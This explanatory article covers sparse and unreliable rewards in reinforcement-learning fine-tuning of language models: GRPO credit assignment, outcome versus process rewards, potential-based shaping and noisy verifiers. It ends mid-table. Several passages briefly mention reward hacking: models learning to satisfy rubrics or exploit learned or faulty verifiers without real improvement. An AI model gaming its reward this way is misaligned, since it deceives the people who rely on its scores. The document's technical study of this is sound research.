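# Sparse and Unreliable Rewards in Fine-Tuning Language Models for Tasks with Logical Constraints

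## How language models are fine-tuned with rewards, and what a logical constraint is

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that teaches the model to follow instructions, write working code or solve puzzles. Much of fine-tuning is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing actions, which here are tokens.

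Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024) argued in *RLSF* that common reward-based methods often fall short on tasks that need specialist knowledge. They objected to "unsound black-box reward models", reliance on "sparse scalar rewards" and the difficulty of collecting human preferences. An unsound reward model sometimes gives a wrong answer a high score. The term comes from logic, where a sound procedure never accepts anything false. A sparse scalar reward is a single number for a whole answer, and that number is often zero. The researchers proposed reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback, which takes scores for individual tokens from compilers, algebra systems and similar tools.

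How far the complaint holds depends on which method of fine-tuning one has in mind, and the standard method has changed since they wrote.

### Imitation, human preference and automatic checks

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward. People, or sometimes other models, write example answers, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to each token of those examples. This works well for teaching a format or a style, but less well for problems with many right answers, because training measures closeness to the one answer in the data and doesn't check whether a different answer is also right.

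Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a learned judge. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, using 33,000 prompts. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, training minimizes

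$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores therefore amounts to a prediction that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The reward model learns what people tend to prefer, and people differ: in this project the labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

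In the last step, the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy. PPO also trains a value model to predict how much reward to expect from a partly written answer. Tokens that lead to more reward than predicted become more likely. PPO clips each update to limit how far the policy moves. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty at every token for drifting from the SFT model, to keep the policy from over-optimizing an imperfect reward model.

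Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key, running unit tests or passing a proof to a theorem prover. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe that put RLVR after SFT and preference tuning. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, made the approach widely known. DeepSeek used rules to score mathematics, code and logic problems, and kept learned reward models for general requests such as writing.

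"Conventional" in the RLSF paper mostly means RLHF, which its abstract calls a standard approach. Automatic checks already existed in May 2024. Jha and colleagues compared their method with a yes-or-no reward for whether code compiles, which they described as common in work on code generation. By 2026, RLVR had overtaken RLHF for reasoning tasks, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm there. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current pipeline. Its developers used rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, they dropped reward models that output only a number and had the policy itself act as a judge, guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria). They then replaced the final mixed round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities token by token.

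For mathematics, code and proofs, rewards no longer usually come from a model trained on human preferences, so questions about reliability now mostly concern the programs that check answers. The complaint that rewards are sparse, with a single number for a whole answer, fits today's practice better than it fitted RLHF.

### How GRPO turns one score into training

Most RLVR work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of PPO. The value model in PPO is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO does without it. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the yardstick. (The first version of GRPO took its rewards from a learned model, so the algorithm and the automatic check are separate choices.)

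The advantage of answer $i$, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std} + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, the mean and standard deviation run over the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Then:

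- each right answer gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$
- each wrong answer gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$

The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65 and each of the others' −0.38, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rare in its group. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

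GRPO then assigns $A_i$ to every token of answer $i$. If the first 390 tokens of a 400-token wrong answer are sound and an arithmetic error comes at token 391, all 400 tokens still get −0.58. If a right answer tries an approach that fails before finding one that works, every token gets +1.73, including those from the failed approach. The probabilities of individual tokens may still change by different amounts, but the reward does not distinguish between the tokens.

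Training can still work because, across many groups, a sound step should turn up more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so the misplaced credit partly averages out. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a success or failure. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter answers. But answers are often long, and Zhang puts easy mathematics at around 500 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's average on a 2025 competition at about 23,000.

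### Outcome rewards, process rewards and verifiers

An outcome reward scores only the finished answer. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as a function that is zero at every token except the last, where it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A process reward scores the separate steps. A learned model that supplies these step scores is called a process reward model (PRM).

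GRPO can also use process rewards. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a PRM scores each step, the algorithm normalizes the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. Suppose an answer has three steps with normalized scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. Tokens in the first step get an advantage of −0.5, those in the second get −1.0, and those in the third get −1.5. The first two steps are penalized because a bad step followed them, but less than the bad step itself.

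The kind of reward is separate from the kind of model that produces it, though people often confuse the two. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, explains that outcome and process supervision differ in how finely they divide feedback over time, and that researchers can train a step-scoring model without step-by-step labels. A process reward also doesn't require a learned model; for example, a compiler can locate an error on line 12 without any training.

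A verifier decides whether an answer earns reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, sorts verifiers into programs that compare an answer with a reference, programs that execute the answer (unit tests, proof checkers) and language models that judge it. Verifier errors are departures from the true reward, which is the score the designer intends. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards. A false negative is a right answer that it does not reward, as when a text comparison rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that earn reward, not the share of rewarded answers that are wrong.

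Whether a reward is correct sometimes depends on what the designer intended to reward. If a student model reaches the right number by two mistakes that cancel out, a final-answer check will reward it, which is a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning and not just a right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early comparison of outcome and process supervision, used two versions of outcome supervision because domains differ in how prone they are to such false positives. One version came from checking final answers and the other from a large process-supervised reward model (PRM). The paper treats supervision by the large PRM as the more relevant baseline, but acknowledges that the choice is unclear and that readers may judge differently.

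### What makes a constraint logical

A logical constraint is a rule that an output must satisfy exactly. Examples include the typing rules of a programming language, the valence rules that limit how many bonds an atom can form, and the rules of inference in a formal proof.

The Game of 24, one of the tasks in the RLSF paper, is about the smallest useful example. The player gets four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Take 4, 7, 8 and 8. One solution is

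$$(7 - 8 \div 8) \times 4 = 24$$

The expression $8 \times (7 - 4)$ also equals 24, but it gets a reward of zero because it leaves out an 8. So does $4 + 7 + 8 + 8$, which uses all four numbers but equals 27. The rules combine like a product of zeros and ones, so breaking any one of them makes the whole reward zero.

The failed attempt isn't close to a solution in practice either. The player can't insert the missing 8 into $8 \times (7 - 4)$ and keep the total at 24, so they have to start again with a different idea. A score based on how many of the numbers an expression uses would give this attempt three quarters of the marks, but would be a poor measure of how much work remains.

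In essay writing, by contrast, a good argument with a weak final paragraph still makes a fairly good essay, and an editor can repair the paragraph without changing the argument. Rubric-based rewards allow for this by giving partial credit. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with imperfect judges, uses a separate list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted sum. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an essay that misses only the last criterion keeps 90% of the total. However, the list isn't based on an exact rule for what makes an essay good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rubric remains a proxy for quality, and that training pushes the model to pass the rubric whether or not the essays get better.

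Trainers can also give partial credit on a task with logical constraints, for instance by rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes. This may help training, but for someone who needs every test to pass, the goal is still a program that passes them all.

Some exact rules can't be checked exactly. A few lines of code can correctly check any answer to the Game of 24. But Jha and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in general whether C++ code does what its description specifies, and they instead accept code that passes a test suite. When an exact checker exists, it can often supply a certificate, which is a record of why an output passes or fails, such as a compiler's list of errors with line numbers.

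### Rarity, placement and accuracy

The literature uses the word "sparse" inconsistently. Jha and colleagues say that the signal from an RLHF reward model can be sparse, while Zhang calls the same signal dense. Both descriptions make sense, because the reward model gives an informative score to practically every answer, but only one score per answer.

Three properties of a reward need separate names:

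- **Rarity** is how seldom the policy earns a reward above zero.
- **Placement** is how finely the reward picks out parts of an answer.
- **Accuracy** is how often the reward agrees with the true reward.

| Source of reward | Rarity | Placement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF reward model | A graded score for every answer | Whole answer | A learned estimate of preference |
| Final-answer check (RLVR) | Zero until the policy gets one right | Whole answer | Exact, apart from faults in the checker or answer key |
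| Process reward model | A score for every step | Single steps | A learned estimate |
| Compiler errors by line | Feedback on most attempts | Single lines | Dependable on syntax, no information on what the program does |

How rarely a model earns reward depends on both the policy and the task. With the same check on the same puzzle, a weak model almost never earns reward, while a strong one often does. In the reverse-curriculum paper, starting the model partway through a worked solution, closer to the answer, made rewards less rare without changing their placement, since the model still received a single reward at the end. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) likewise separates placement from rarity, listing as two limits of RLVR that credit is uniform within an answer and that there is no signal when every sampled answer is wrong.

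A reward's placement and its accuracy are also separate properties, though in practice finer placement often means lower accuracy. *VeriGate* (2026), which tries to combine outcome and process rewards in GRPO, describes outcome rewards as reliable but sparse, and process rewards as finer but open to bias and exploitation because a learned model produces them. The compiler in the table interests the solver researchers because it offers fine placement without a learned judge.

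Sparsity can also make rewards less reliable. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. If 500 answers in 1,000 are right, it rewards 450 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so about one reward in twenty is a mistake. If only 10 in 1,000 are right, the same verifier rewards 9 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so most of its rewards are mistakes.

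## Theory: why one final reward teaches less as solutions get longer

Right answers get rarer as solutions get longer, and a simple model shows how fast. Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, the policy gets each step right with probability $q$, the steps are independent, and the policy never goes back to fix a mistake. The answer earns a reward only if every step is right, which happens with probability

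$$p = q^n$$

With $q = 0.9$, a policy succeeds about once in 8 answers at 20 steps (12%), once in 194 at 50 steps (0.5%) and once in roughly 38,000 at 100 steps. Small differences in skill have a large effect on these rates. A policy with $q = 0.99$ solves the 50-step problem 61% of the time.

### What a group of eight answers can teach

GRPO learns nothing from a uniform group, in which every answer gets the same reward. If the policy writes $G$ independent answers, all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both can't happen at once, so

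$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this probability for groups of eight when each step is right 90% of the time.

| Steps | Chance that an answer is right | Chance of a uniform group | Information in one reward, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 1.6% | 0.98 bits |
| 10 | 35% | 3.3% | 0.93 bits |
| 20 | 12% | 35% | 0.53 bits |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% | 0.047 bits |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.98% | 0.0004 bits |

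At 20 and 50 steps, practically all the uniform groups are groups of failures. (A group also goes uniform when every answer passes, which is harmless if the checker is sound.)

The last column is the entropy of the reward,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is the average amount of information in the result of an event with probability $p$. A binary reward can't convey more than $H(p)$ bits about anything, including which steps went wrong. The ceiling is 1 bit, when the policy succeeds half the time. At 50 steps the policy needs more than 20 answers to collect one bit, and the average hides a lopsided split: a success carries 7.6 bits because it is so surprising, while a failure carries less than 0.01. Nearly everything the policy learns comes from one answer in 194.

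Marking each step can convey much more information than marking only the final answer. For fifty independent steps, each right 90% of the time, the step marks carry up to 23 bits. In a proof or a puzzle, it often makes no sense to mark steps that build on an error, so a fairer comparison is with a checker that stops at the first mistake. That checker conveys at most 4.7 bits per answer, still about 100 times as much as the final mark. These figures are upper limits, and a training algorithm may use only a little of the information.

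### Where the model is too simple

In practice, steps depend on each other and vary in difficulty. Guo (2026) derives the same law in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of language models, and notes that it is exact when step errors are independent, as in a single line of reasoning without self-correction. Dependence between steps can make the true success rate higher or lower than the law predicts.

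Self-correction helps most. If the policy notices and repairs eight out of ten of its mistakes, its effective step accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.98, and it solves the 50-step problem 36% of the time. A failed attempt during a search often doesn't count as a mistake in this calculation. For example, a model playing the Game of 24 can try an expression, see that it makes 27 and drop it.

Uneven difficulty can also produce a reasonable overall success rate even when many prompts provide no learning signal. Suppose step accuracy is 0.99 on half the problems and 0.81 on the other half. The policy then solves 30% of the 50-step problems, compared with 0.5% if step accuracy were 0.9 on all of them. On the harder half, however, it succeeds only about once in 38,000 attempts. Similarly, if every prompt has a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are uniform. If half the prompts have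 a rate of 95% and half have a rate of 5%, the average is still 50%, but 66% of groups are uniform.

So the formula poorly predicts any particular model's success rate, but it shows what happens on prompts where mistakes accumulate and the policy doesn't repair them.

### No success at all, or success with blurred credit

Outcome rewards run into two different problems on long solutions. In the 50-step case the policy usually has no success to learn from. In the 20-step case about 65% of groups contain at least one success, but the credit is blurred. A failed 20-step answer contains 17.7 correct steps on average, and GRPO's uniform advantage makes all of them less likely along with the faulty ones. (Save the Good Prefix, a method that protects the steps before the first error, addresses this waste.)

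The misplaced credit averages out over many groups, but more slowly as solutions get longer. Since one wrong step makes the whole answer fail, getting a given step right raises the chance of reward from zero to $q^{n-1}$, the probability that the other $n-1$ steps are also right. That is 14% at 20 steps and 0.6% at 50.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem about the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update. This ratio is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of the updates from individual answers. Averaging over $N$ answers multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$.

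In their setting, a task consists of $n$ intermediate results, which they call reasoning points, and some points are prerequisites of others. Once the policy has reached a point's prerequisites, it reaches the point itself with the same fixed probability, here $q$, independently of everything else. Fu and colleagues compared three rewards:

- For one reward at the end, given only if every point is reached, the ratio shrinks as $q^{n/2}$.
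- For one score at the end equal to the fraction of points reached, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, under some conditions on how the points depend on one another.
- For a separate reward at each turn that reaches a new point, it grows as $\sqrt{n}$ if the points are unrelated, and stays roughly constant if each point depends on the one before.

Only successful answers contribute to the update, so the average update shrinks in proportion to $p$. Its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$, as it does for any rare event. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is therefore about $\sqrt{p} = q^{n/2}$, which falls exponentially with the number of steps $n$. The number of answers needed to keep the update equally clear grows as $1/p$. Going from 20 steps to 50 makes successes about 24 times rarer, so it takes about 24 times as many answers.

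The comparison also shows that, in this model, the exponential loss comes from the rarity of rewards, and the remaining loss comes from spreading credit over the whole answer. Scoring the fraction of points reached still gives one number for the whole answer, but it reduces the exponential loss to a modest one. Crediting the right turns improves on this by a further factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for a strict sequence and $n$ for unrelated points.

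The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It leaves out self-correction and differences in difficulty, and it applies to a plain update without GRPO's comparison to the group average. Even with step rewards, the later points in a strict sequence are hard to learn. With $q = 0.9$, the policy reaches only about nine points on average, even if the sequence is much longer, so at first it learns only about the early ones.

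### Testing the theorem

Fu and colleagues propose progressive point matching, which needs one reference solution per problem. A language model extracts the reasoning points from that solution. During training, the policy earns reward for each segment of its answer that reaches new points. If the policy reaches a later result by another route, it gets credit for the earlier points that the result makes unnecessary. Reaching the final answer earns full credit.

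One test used a task with logical constraints. The model had to solve $n$ separate arithmetic puzzles like the Game of 24, and it succeeded only if all $n$ answers were right. A program could check each puzzle exactly. As predicted, the advantage of turn-by-turn rewards over outcome rewards grew exponentially with $n$ on this task, and more slowly on a sequence of matrix operations in which each step depended on the last.

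The next experiment used synthetic word problems, where a Gemini model had to judge which points an answer had reached. The table shows success rates after training on 400 million tokens.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
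| Points reached, one score per answer | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The outcome reward did slightly better than segment-level points on the shortest problems but fell behind on longer ones. Rewarding each segment for being logically correct did worse than the outcome reward at every length, so more frequent rewards alone didn't produce the gains. However, the judge for that baseline was at a disadvantage because it saw each segment without the text before it. The segment-level method also included the outcome reward, and without it, success on the longest problems was 6.3%, hardly better than no training.

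The hardest test used 382 mathematics problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts within a budget of about 8,000 tokens. About 0.2% of answers were usable for training with outcome rewards, compared with about 95% with progressive point matching. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a budget of 4,000 tokens and tested it with 16,000. Its success rate stayed at 0.4% with outcome rewards but rose to 3.5% with progressive point matching, which also raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 2.3% to 14.8%.

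That is good evidence that partial credit can start learning where outcome rewards can't. But the new method also had solutions written by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result isn't a clean comparison of sparse and dense rewards. Privileged On-Policy Exploration is a fairer comparison because it puts the opening of the same solutions into some of its prompts. It reached 1.2%.

The advantage was much less clear where successes were already common. On another set of mathematics problems, the base model succeeded 15.6% of the time. After training on that set, the model with outcome rewards scored 56.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the model with progressive point matching scored 53.5%. On a second competition, the model with outcome rewards scored 35.4% and the one with progressive point matching scored 37.9%.

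### When outcome and step rewards are nearly equivalent

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* seems to contradict all this. It proves that, if the data have good coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

The proof works by converting one kind of data into the other. The learner has a fixed set of answers, each with a total reward that is the sum of unseen step rewards. It splits the data in half and uses one half to fit a model of step rewards whose sums match the totals. It then fills in step rewards for the other half and hands them to any algorithm that needs them. For a policy $\pi$, the error in the estimated value is at most a constant times

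$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of answers, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Everything else is in $C$, the coverage coefficient.

Coverage means that the data include the situations a better policy would encounter. For each combination of a situation and an action, there is a ratio of how often it occurs under $\pi$ to how often it occurs in the data, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a solution passes through ten checkpoints, with two equally good routes to each. Solutions in the data take routes at random, while $\pi$ always takes the left one. The all-left path has a probability of 1 in 1,024 in the data, so a ratio based on whole paths would be 1,024. But half the solutions in the data take the left route to any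 given checkpoint, so $C$ is only 2. The paper's technical advance is to show that this smaller number is enough for outcome data.

Language models often lose that benefit because it depends on different paths meeting at the same checkpoint. If the situation is the entire text so far, two different texts never meet. The last situation then identifies the whole path, and the two ratios are equal. To get the smaller ratio, the learner has to recognize that two proofs of a lemma lead to the same situation, which Fu and colleagues try to capture with their reasoning points.

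Coverage is poor whenever successes are rare. If the data contain successes at a rate $p$ and the target policy always succeeds, at least one successful ending is at least $1/p$ times as common under the target policy as in the data. $C$ is therefore at least $1/p$, or 194 for the 50-step example and about 38,000 for 100 steps. For a given accuracy, the bound on the number of answers grows as $H^3 C$. Doubling the length from 50 to 100 multiplies $H^3$ by 8 and this minimum value of $C$ by 194, so coverage raises the bound more than the polynomial factor does.

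A small puzzle can have good coverage despite its logical constraints. In the Game of 24, a player combines two numbers at a time, and there are at most $36 \times 18 \times 6 = 3{,}888$ sequences of moves. Random play covers all of them, so $C$ can't exceed 3,888.

Poor coverage only partly reconciles the two results. It explains why the equivalence offers no practical guarantee on very hard problems, but not why step rewards should do better there, because a learner with step rewards and the same fixed data needs coverage too. Two other differences explain more. First, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* compares two ways of reporting the same total reward, whereas partial credit changes the total, so that failed answers no longer all score zero. Second, Fu and colleagues trained on fresh answers, and coverage improves during such training because a policy that gets better at early steps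 reaches later ones more often.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from fresh answers. It again finds that outcome rewards require only about $H$ times as many samples as step rewards when a related quantity, coverability, is small. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that coverability equals a sum with one probability for each combination of situation and action at a given step. Each is the greatest probability with which any allowed policy could reach that combination. With three options at each of 20 steps, no merging of paths and no limit on the policies, the sum is $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion. Pretraining narrows the policies worth considering, but nobody can determine the resulting sum by inspecting a language model.

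Chen and colleagues also showed that the equivalence has limits unrelated to length. They constructed two-step problems in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. With step rewards, a learner needs a number of attempts that grows about as $d^2$, while with outcome rewards it needs exponentially many in $d$. They also found that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it, much as in the method for fixed data, can fail completely, because the learner may never visit the places where the model is wrong.

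An equivalence up to polynomial factors can still leave a large difference in how many examples training needs. Guo argues that training a verifier with step labels takes fewer examples by a factor of about $n/\ln n$, or 6.7 for 20 steps, and measured a factor of 4.8 on a mathematics benchmark. However, this result concerns verifiers rather than policies, and Guo concedes that the underlying bounds are too loose to predict how much data a real model needs.

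### How far back a final mark can reach

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, starts from factory inspection: if a product fails its final test after a hundred stages, how many failures must an engineer see to find the faulty stage? In the mathematical version, step $t$ is either sound or faulty, and all later steps work in the same way in both cases. Each later step blurs the difference. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each step, then telling the two cases apart takes at least

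$$N \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

final outcomes, where $\Delta^2$ measures the difference just after step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the total error probability that the engineer will accept. Turned around, this gives a critical horizon of about $\ln(N\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$ steps. With a million outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, final outcomes can identify faults up to 110 steps back. With $\eta = 0.7$ they reach only 32.

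The simple model from the start of the section fits this framework. A partial solution is either valid or spoiled, a spoiled one stays spoiled, and a valid one stays valid at each step with probability $q$. Emadi's method for bounding $\eta$ from the overlap between outcomes gives $\eta \le q$, so the difference shrinks at least as fast with each step as the success rate does.

The final reward teaches less in longer solutions because later mistakes hide earlier ones, not because of length alone. If later steps never failed, $\eta$ could equal 1, and the final reward would reveal an early error however many steps followed it. Repairs also make early errors harder to detect, but this is mostly harmless, since a mistake that the policy reliably repairs has little effect on the result.

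Emadi writes that the equivalence between outcome and step rewards doesn't apply to deep processes because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially, which agrees with the $1/p$ calculation. The lower bound covers only tests that use the final outcomes. A learner that also compares the intermediate text of many answers has more information, so the bound doesn't show that it must fail.

With $\eta = 0.9$, doubling the number of sampled answers extends the horizon by only six to seven steps. Intermediate checks help far more. If a 50-step solution is checked after every tenth step, no step is more than ten steps from a check, and the fraction of the difference that can survive rises from 0.5% to 35%. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when every step blurs the difference equally. Spacing out the checks is useful when the solver is slow, because it may not have to check every line.

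### Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Step rewards can change what the policy is trained to do. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and every valid step earns 1. A correct five-step solution then scores 15, while an answer with 30 true but useless statements and no conclusion scores 30.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to add dense rewards without this problem, known as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that rates every partial solution. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the policy receives the ordinary reward plus

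$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. With $\gamma = 1$, the added terms cancel in pairs over a whole answer, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the designer sets the potential of every finished answer to zero, all answers to a prompt gain or lose the same amount. The best policy stays the best.

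In a puzzle with four clues, the potential can be the number of clues that the partial solution satisfies. An answer that satisfies three clues and then stops earns +1 three times and −3 at the end, for a total of 0. A full solution earns +1 four times, −4 at the end, and +1 for being correct, for a total of 1. Padding the answer doesn't increase the total, nor does satisfying a clue, breaking it and satisfying it again.

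The same idea explains another result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. Step rewards are often made from outcomes by estimating the chance of success from each point in an answer. The paper proves that rewarding the *change* in expected success at each step is safe, while rewarding its level can lead to a worse policy. The changes are potential differences, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed. Rewarding the level would give an answer 24 points for spending 30 steps at an 80% chance of success, even though it made no progress during those steps.

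The property that makes shaping safe also limits how much it helps when rewards are rare. Shaping adds only a constant to the total for each prompt, so it also leaves the *average* training update unchanged. It can reduce the noise and speed up algorithms that look only a few steps ahead. But three failed answers with totals of zero still have totals of zero after shaping, so a version of GRPO that compares whole answers still finds no difference between them. Potentials based on the chance of success are also flat when the policy never succeeds from any state.

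Progressive point matching gets its signal by breaking the rule. Fu and colleagues explain that it matches potential-based shaping until the answer ends, but then lets a failed answer keep its partial credit. They prove that the best policies stay the same if some policy can reach the goal practically every time, but may change otherwise. Suppose a problem has ten points and the model has two strategies. The first always reaches nine points but never the answer. The second solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches no points. Partial credit favors the first strategy, which averages nine points against five, although the outcome reward favors the second.

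This is a danger for tasks with logical constraints, because a nearly right solution is usually still wrong. Emadi gives the example of a policy that has a 99% chance of getting each step right. Over 100 steps it averages 99 correct steps, but only 37% of its solutions are valid. Emadi also examined 50 chains of reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems and found that 16% had at least 80% of their steps right but a wrong final answer.

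The practical importance of the formal guarantee is less certain. The guarantee requires a rule that gives full credit for reaching the goal, and Fu and colleagues tested their method without that rule. On the near-impossible mathematics problems, removing the rule cut the success rate from 3.5% to 2.1% when they trained with 4,000 tokens, but raised it slightly, from 3.9% to 4.1%, when they trained with 8,000.

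## Theory: how errors in a reward change what a model learns

The calculations so far assumed that every reward was correct, but real verifiers make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, while mistakes that the policy can learn to cause may lead it to learn the wrong behavior.

Let $a$ be the verifier's false positive rate and $b$ its false negative rate. Write $r^*$ for the true reward (1 or 0) and $r$ for the reward that the verifier gives. A right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong answer earns $a$, so

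$$E[r \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

If the policy is right with probability $p$, its average reward is $a + (1-a-b)\,p$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which on average leaves about

$$(1-a-b)(r^* - p) = J\,(r^* - p)$$

The $a$ cancels because it is part of every answer's expected reward. An exact verifier would leave $r^* - p$, so errors shrink the useful signal by the factor $J = 1-a-b$, which statisticians call Youden's index. $J$ is the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.88.

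GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors change too. In large groups, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu = a + Jp$ is the average reward.

### What the sign of J decides

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed the average effect of GRPO's updates on a single prompt, ignoring the luck of which answers the policy happens to sample. This is a mean-field analysis. In the simplest version, where an answer is just right or wrong, the success probability changes at the rate

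$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything except $J$ is positive when $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction:

- If $J > 0$, the success rate climbs towards 100%. Errors change only the speed, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate".
- If $J = 0$, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Nothing changes on average, and the policy only drifts with the luck of sampling.
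- If $J < 0$, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and the success rate falls towards zero.

In their code-generation runs with artificial errors, learning did change direction at $J = 0$. A policy that never solves a prompt stays at $p = 0$ whatever the value of $J$.

The analysis applies to each prompt separately, so a dataset with a high average $J$ can still contain prompts where $J$ is negative. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one problem. The verifier then rejects every right answer ($b = 1$) and accepts any answer that matches the faulty key, so $J = -a$. Training lowers the success rate on that problem, even if $J$ is 0.95 across the dataset.

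El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found an exception to "rate, not fate". They proved that when training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, as InstructGPT's did, random errors lower the success rate at which training settles, however long it runs. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $p_0$ is the starting success rate, training settles where

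$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

Verifier errors can have only a small effect on the final success rate. For a policy that starts at 10% and a heavy penalty of $\beta = 1$, the verifier with a $J$ of 0.88 gives a final success rate of 41%, compared with 45% for an exact verifier. With $\beta = 0.1$, both rates exceed 99.9%.

### The same verifier on easier and harder problems

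A verifier's rewards are less reliable when right answers are rarer, as the earlier example of 1,000 answers showed. The table illustrates this for the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and includes the number of extra training answers needed.

| Answers that are right | Right answers rewarded, per 100,000 | Wrong answers rewarded, per 100,000 | Rewards that are correct | Answers needed, relative to an exact verifier |
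|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,000 | 1,400 | 95% | 1.25 times |
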